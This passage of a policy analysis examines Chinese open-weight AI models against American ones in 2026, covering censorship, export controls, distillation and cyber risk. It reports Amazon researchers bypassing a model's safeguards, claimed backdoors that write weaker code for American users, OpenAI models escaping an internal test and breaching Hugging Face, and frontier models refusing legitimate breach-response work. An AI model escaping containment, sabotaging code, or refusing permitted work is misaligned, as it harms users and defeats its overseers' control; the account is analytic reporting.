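A model can also influence people through its answers, even without lock-in. Chinese law requires companies that offer chatbots to the public to keep politically forbidden content out of them. Some of the training used to comply with this rule remains in the weights that foreigners download.

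*Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu, 2026) tested four Chinese models and five American models from OpenAI and Meta on 145 questions about Chinese politics. DeepSeek refused to answer 36% of them and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32%, while the American models refused fewer than 3%. When the Chinese models did answer, their responses tended to be shorter and less accurate. All of these models are older than K2.6, so the percentages do not describe the latest releases.

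Slanted answers are harder for users to notice than refusals. In a 2025 evaluation, the American government's CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models it compared them with. CAISI is part of a government that competes with China, but its finding is consistent with Pan and Xu's.

Deliberate fine-tuning can remove much of this censorship. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek's R1 with the censorship trained out. Its staff identified about 300 topics that the Chinese government censors, collected 40,000 prompts about them in several languages, and trained the model on factual answers. Perplexity reported that the new version answered freely on a test of more than 1,000 examples and reasoned as well as the original. However, Perplexity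 was testing its own product, and a model that passes on known topics can still be slanted on others.

Ordinary fine-tuning gives much less assurance. None of the seven tests in the AfriqueQwen study covers political questions, so a developer could adapt Qwen to Hausa or Yoruba without learning whether the censorship had survived. *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT* reports that AI Singapore trained the model, the latest from Singapore whose training is public, to imitate the outputs of a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters. That method may well pass on the larger model's handling of political questions along with its skills, and the listed tests would not reveal it.

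Censorship doesn't matter much for most of the work that made Chinese models popular on OpenRouter. Coding agents, for example, rarely have to answer questions about Tiananmen Square in 1989. The risk is greater in schools, public information services and news summaries, and Malaysia's platform is meant to serve education. A government can test a model for censorship before adopting it. If the weights are open, it can also correct the problems it finds, whereas with a closed model it would have to rely on the developer to correct them.

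### What it would mean to set the standard

Chinese influence varies greatly from one kind of standard to another.

The standards for file formats and interfaces are mostly American or international. AI Singapore instructs developers to load its Qwen model with software from Hugging Face, an American company, and to send it requests in OpenAI's format, as OpenRouter's customers do. These conventions make Chinese models easy to adopt and just as easy to replace.

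Chinese developers have more influence over technical design. Cursor's engineers helped write code that lets a widely used open-source library run efficiently with a particular set of internal dimensions. Programmers call these the "DeepSeek shapes" because DeepSeek's models made them common, and Kimi K2.5 has them too. American engineers thus adapted shared software to a Chinese design, but this influence gives DeepSeek no way to charge anyone or cut off anyone's access.

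Sharma considers the number format UE8M0 a more strategic example. DeepSeek adopted it in August 2025 and said it was designed for the next generation of Chinese chips. The format compactly stores the scaling factor that a group of low-precision numbers shares. She says almost no one had heard of it, but it belongs to a family of formats that a group of mostly American companies, including Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft, had published in 2023. Cursor used the same kind of scaling factor to train Composer 2 on Nvidia chips. DeepSeek's choice may help Chinese chipmakers coordinate, but it does not tie users to their products.

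Huawei built a strong position through formal standards committees. It became a leader in patents that companies have declared essential to 5G, and every manufacturer of 5G equipment needs licences for such patents. It could also propose a redesign of the internet's architecture at the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency. Open-weight models give their makers nothing comparable. Moonshot cannot collect royalties from companies that copy Kimi's design, and the main international committee on AI standards, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, has an American secretariat.

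Beijing has made the most visible progress in building an institution to discuss government rules. Xi welcomed the creation of WAICO, a Shanghai-based organisation, in July. Its founding members include Indonesia, Brazil, Malaysia, South Africa, Pakistan and Russia. A Chinese official told Chatham House that Beijing plans to add many more members, mostly other developing countries.

Chatham House argues that China's efforts to lead on AI rules would carry little weight without its popular models. That is plausible, but governments can also join for the training places or to stay on good terms with Beijing, and those reasons don't depend on Kimi. The proposed rules are still general. For example, Xi wants AI to remain under human control, with laws, monitoring and emergency systems to keep it safe. Chatham House points out that in China "human control" effectively means control by Communist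 Party bodies, and Brazil or South Africa could agree to the same wording and mean something quite different.

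## How American and Chinese controls on access changed the competition

A government can change demand for a model without affecting its price or quality by making customers doubt that they will keep access to it. The US government raised that doubt about American models in June 2026, and reports a month later that China might restrict foreign access did the same for Chinese models.

Suppose a closed model is worth g dollars a month more to a company than an open-weight model it could run itself. Suddenly losing the closed model would cost the company C, and the chance of that in any month is q. If these are the only two options, the closed model is the better choice as long as

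g > qC

The company can also keep the closed model and prepare an open one as a backup. If that costs k a month and reduces the loss to c, it is worth doing when

q(C − c) > k

Suppose a closed model is worth $20,000 a month more to a company than an open one, and losing access to it would cost the company $500,000 without a backup or $100,000 with one. If keeping an open model ready as a backup costs $2,000 a month, the backup is worth having once the monthly risk of losing access exceeds 0.5%, but the company should give up the closed model only if the risk exceeds 18%. Uncertainty about access should therefore lead many companies to prepare a backup but few to switch. An unused backup adds almost nothing to token counts.

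### The June 2026 order

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable had strong safeguards and was meant for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities, and the government learned of their report.

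On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before exporting either model. News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026) quotes the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, as applying this requirement to exports "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Export law also counts giving a foreign national access inside the United States as an export, so the order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the order an unprecedented extension of export controls to AI models and to access to them.

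Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that the letter gave no details of the security concern, and said that applying the same standard across the industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) reported a week later that the order was worrying other developers and their customers.

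Commerce lifted the order in two steps. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that on 26 June the department allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos to a list of approved organisations, in a letter that said the talks had "yielded significant progress". The same day, OpenAI limited access to its new GPT-5.6 after discussions with the administration. On 30 June Lutnick announced that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable returned on 1 July, just under 19 days after the shutdown.

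It came back with a new filter that blocks the Amazon researchers' technique in more than 99% of cases and sends blocked requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8. The filter also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. Anthropic promised to give the government expanded early access to its most capable new models and computing power to test them.

Anthropic's tests raise doubts about what the order achieved. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, a successor to K2.6, all found the same vulnerabilities as Fable. Every model Anthropic tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if the result is right, the order kept foreigners from using Fable for something a Chinese model could already do.

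### Whether the order drove users to Chinese models

Tan and Li report that shares in Chinese AI companies rose by as much as 48% after the order. Five senators wrote to the administration on 3 August that the share price of one Chinese laboratory on an American trade blacklist had roughly doubled (U.S. Senate, 2026). They did not name the laboratory, but it was almost certainly Z.ai. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, four days after the order. CAISI (2026) judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at the time, so investors had a strong new product to react to as well as the order.

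Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, used the episode as a sales argument, telling a forum in Paris that Europe had all its eggs in one basket and should choose a second. According to The Economist, the loss of Fable prompted many companies to examine their dependence on individual laboratories and experiment with open-weight models. Raffi Krikorian of Mozilla called it a "shot across the bow". The senators feared that customers would avoid using American models for critical work if they could not predict their access.

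The OpenRouter figures that The Economist reported for June seem to support this. Use of the top American laboratories' models rose by two-thirds that month, while use of the Chinese ones tripled. The two groups had been about equal in May, so in June the Chinese models were used about 1.8 times as much as the American ones. Use would have stayed about equal if both had grown at the same rate, so the gap needs an explanation specific to Chinese models.

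The order probably did not cause most of that increase. Fable had been on sale for only three days, so few customers could have come to rely on it. Those who wanted a replacement could use Opus 4.8, which scored 56 on Artificial Analysis' index that summer, compared with 51 for GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 was not available until mid-July. Fable also cost $2.75 per task on that index, while DeepSeek's models cost only a few cents, so most of the work that went to DeepSeek in June was probably not work that Fable had been doing.

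New models explain more of the change than the access controls do. DeepSeek V4 Flash took first place on OpenRouter on 18 May and held it throughout June, so the May figures include only two weeks of its lead, while the June figures include a full month. GLM-5.2 was available for half of June. Free offers may also have contributed, although Tencent's big promotion of Hy3 began on 6 July, too late to affect the June figures.

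If customers had moved to Chinese models because they could not get Fable, some should have moved back the week it returned. But OpenRouter's total volume was flat that week, and the Chinese total among the top nine models rose, even excluding the StepFun model that had just entered the list.

The tripling is also hard to reconcile with National Business Daily's count. Together, the two groups in The Economist's comparison grew by 133%, but the platform's weekly volume grew by 62% between late May and late June. Either other models' share of usage fell sharply or the two sources counted different things.

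The order may have had a larger effect on governments and big companies, which OpenRouter hardly covers and which take months to switch suppliers. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology policy group in Washington, told Tan and Li that users were "reasonably concerned" about the reliability of American access. That concern could affect contracts for years, but nobody has yet measured it.

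### American restrictions and proposals

The United States has no general ban on Chinese models, and its main prohibition covers defence and intelligence work. Section 1532 of the fiscal 2026 defence act, which became law in December 2025, gave the Pentagon 30 days to remove AI made by DeepSeek or its parent, High Flyer, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *AGORA AI governance tracker roundup 4*. The act also bars contractors from using such systems in their defence work. WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025) adds that the defence secretary can grant waivers for purposes such as research, testing and counterterrorism, and that the act gives similar instructions for the intelligence agencies.

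The act probably also covers Kimi. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* describes a ban that extends to systems from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The law firm Freshfields says the provisions mainly target DeepSeek and High Flyer, but that contractors must investigate the origins and ownership of any AI they use. Such an investigation is difficult when a product contains a renamed or retrained Chinese model.

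Senators have sent the Commerce Department several letters about Chinese models. In August 2025, seven Republicans led by Ted Budd asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to investigate whether Chinese open models were sending Americans' data to China (MeriTalk). On 29 July 2026, Cotton (2026), who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, asked Lutnick to extend the DeepSeek ban to more Chinese models and to contractors across the government. He was especially concerned that large defence contractors write software with Cursor, whose coding model was built on Kimi.

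The administration has also considered adding more Chinese developers to the Entity List, a trade blacklist of foreign organisations that American companies generally need a licence to supply. An interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms, but the administration held off in June to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). Z.ai's experience suggests that a listing would do little to reduce use of a developer's models. Its GLM-5.2 became popular when the company was already on the list, because the restrictions apply to what Americans sell to Z.ai and do not stop them from downloading its weights.

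Controls on chips could do more harm to future Chinese models. In November, the US Commerce Department introduced a rule that restricts sales of American AI chips to third-party data centres in countries under an arms embargo and requires licences for five more countries (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* treats the rule as part of a wider attempt to block methods Chinese developers have long relied on.

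On 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published the results of a seven-month investigation into why Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor's developer used Chinese models. They found that price, customisation and near-frontier performance drove adoption, and that much of the use was hard to track. The committees recommend supporting American alternatives, recording where Chinese models are running, sharing information about threats and punishing illicit copying. Many of these recommendations would require action by Congress.

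The committees also believe that Beijing is deliberately creating the dependence Demarais describes. They cite an instruction from China's State Council to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and researchers at a state academy who said the approach combines cheap technology exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". These are better evidence of intent than Xi's one sentence on openness in Shanghai. But the phrase about binding comes from the researchers rather than the State Council, and Cursor's decision to train its own model from scratch shows that customers do not always remain dependent.

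### Training on American models' outputs

American officials and companies also accuse Chinese laboratories of distillation. A developer distills a stronger model by sending it many questions, recording its answers and, where possible, its reasoning, and training its own model to produce similar text. This can be much cheaper than finding good answers through trial and error.

In April 2026 the White House alleged that China was running industrial-scale distillation campaigns. The House committees say that federal investigations found major Chinese developers using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models. In October Anthropic reported large-scale attempts to extract Claude's reasoning and abilities. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes Anthropic's countermeasures, which include preventing customers from altering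 the conversation history to get at the model's reasoning. It also notes that by mid-October the U.S. government had not blacklisted any company over distillation.

Distillation is hard to police because many of the requests look like ordinary use. In *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI*, Chan (2026) accepts that distillation helps Chinese laboratories but thinks it alone can't easily explain their progress, because the gap between Kimi K3 and the best American models is small. That is weak evidence, since a laboratory that copied well would also stay close behind.

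The release dates support Chan better. Moonshot introduced K3 on 16 July. By then Fable had been available for only three days in June and about two weeks in July, which left little time to collect its answers and train on them. Moonshot could still have used outputs from older American models. If the new restrictions on distillation and chips work, Chinese models should fall further behind American ones over the next year. If they do not fall further behind, distillation was probably less important than the House committees believe.

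### The security case

The security case against Chinese models combines several risks. One is that they could send private data to China. This risk applies to Chinese companies' own apps and APIs, but not to copies that American providers host.

Hidden sabotage is harder to rule out. Cotton warns that Chinese models may contain backdoors (harmful behaviour that appears only under certain conditions) and that audits offer limited assurance. He also cites a claim by the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton that Chinese models write lower-quality and more vulnerable code when the user is American. A company can partly protect itself by testing the code, as it should with code from any model, but it cannot test every condition that might trigger a backdoor.

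Official evaluations have mostly measured a third risk, that criminals or hostile states could use the models for hacking. In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro solved about 32% of a set of difficult security challenges, compared with 71% for GPT-5.5. CAISI estimated DeepSeek's score from a subset of the tasks.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Moonshot's newer model never managed to run its own code on the target in tests with 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. The best American models did so for 20 of the flaws on average. K3 completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network once in ten attempts, while two leading American models completed it six and seven times.

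One success in ten can still be useful to an attacker, because ten attempts would cost about $3,200, or $320 each, at K3's launch prices. This estimate assumes that each attempt used its full limit of 100 million tokens, with 2% output and no discount for caching. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. But the simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result applies only to small, poorly protected systems that an attacker has already entered.

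The evaluators also tested the American models with their safeguards switched off. The public versions would have refused more of the work, so the difference between what an attacker can get from K3 and from a public American model is smaller than the difference in their scores.

Chinese models have improved quickly since then. In August Z.ai said its new GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would delay releasing the weights by two weeks for safety work, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai later released the weights under the permissive MIT licence. The House committees cite an American developer's finding in September that Z.ai's newest open-weight model could build complete attacks about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, Anthropic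 had considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release.

The House report describes breaches at several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. On 24 November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents (CyberScoop, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, 2026). Some attackers used cheap open models, while others bought illicitly resold access to models. The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen.

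Governments have few ways to respond once a developer has released a model's weights. Users can remove the safeguards, copy the files and run the model on private machines, as The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* explains. The House committees estimate that removing the safeguards takes a few thousand dollars of computing. Commerce's letter cut off every Fable user within hours, but the department could not have cut off GLM-5.3's users that way. A ban on American companies using Chinese models would not affect foreign criminals, and domestic criminals could easily ignore it. It would protect companies more from flaws in the models than from attackers who use them.

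### The case for openness and the American open models

Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Dell, Palantir and other organisations urged the government on 24 July to preserve access to downloadable models. According to TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls*, their letter argued that such models support research, competition and customers' control over their own data. Nearly 200 American start-ups also opposed broad restrictions, which they said would raise their costs and strengthen the largest closed-model companies. Both groups had money at stake, because some of the letter's signatories sell the chips and servers that run open models, and the start-ups want cheap models.

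Anthropic, which competes with open models, did not sign the letter. But its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said three days later that the company opposed a blanket ban and preferred controls based on a model's abilities and the risk of misuse. Such controls would apply equally to dangerous American and Chinese open models, and would not restrict most cheap models.

Defenders also benefit from models that nobody can switch off or restrict. In July, OpenAI models escaped from an internal test and broke into the network of Hugging Face, the model repository. According to the senators' letter, as reported by CyberScoop, Hugging Face had to use a Chinese open-weight model to deal with the breach because American frontier models, with their safeguards against misuse, refused too much of the work.

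Cotton and the House committees want American open models to replace the Chinese ones. Nvidia is expanding its Nemotron family, which it expects to increase demand for its chips and software. Thinking Machines, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, released its first open-weight model in July and designed it for customers to adapt. The same week, Elon Musk's SpaceXAI published the code of its coding agent Grok Build, but users still need a model to run it. Axios described these efforts as a scramble to catch up.

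In November, the House committees found that the United States still lacked an open-weight model that could compete with Chinese ones on price and performance. A large part of the reason is that OpenAI and Anthropic earn their revenue from access to models that no one else can host, so publishing their best weights would let every cloud company undercut them. Nvidia can afford to give models away because it sells the chips they run on, and Alibaba can because it sells cloud computing. A ban on Chinese models would create demand for American replacements, but until good ones exist, many customers would have to pay more for a closed model or accept a weaker open one.

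### Whether Beijing will limit foreign access

Chinese officials have discussed controls of their own. A Reuters report from 8 July, carried by The Straits Times as *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), says that in meetings over the previous month, the Ministry of Commerce and companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai discussed limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models, both closed and open. Officials also talked about treating leaks or theft of AI technology as national security offences and restricting who could invest in start-ups. Reuters' sources said the limits might apply only to future models, if they took effect at all.

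Anxiety about Mythos was one motive. Two of the sources said Chinese authorities were deeply worried that Washington could use it to exploit weaknesses in Chinese software. A summary of a May discussion among Chinese legal experts suggests what rules might look like. The experts proposed requiring only a notice from developers of basic open-source tools and a security review for more advanced technology. The most sensitive models would stay private or be available only within China.

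In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) concluded in August that Beijing had not decided how to balance the benefits of openness against its wish for control. He doubts that fear of dissidents will lead to a crackdown, because the state already monitors Chinese platforms closely and the best models need expensive hardware. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese targets are a more likely trigger.

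By early December, Beijing had announced no general limit. After the July report, Moonshot released the weights of K3 and K3.1 Pro, and Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3 despite the model's hacking ability. In November, the House committees still said only that Beijing had "reportedly considered" restrictions.

The threat alone could still reduce demand, just as uncertainty about American access could. But if Beijing blocked the next release, a company that had already downloaded K3 would fall behind only gradually and would have months to find a replacement, whereas Fable's customers had no time to find one. Beijing would also struggle to keep a published model inside China, because foreign providers could start offering it as soon as they had a single copy. An effective limit would have to stop companies from publishing their best weights at all, including to Chinese customers.
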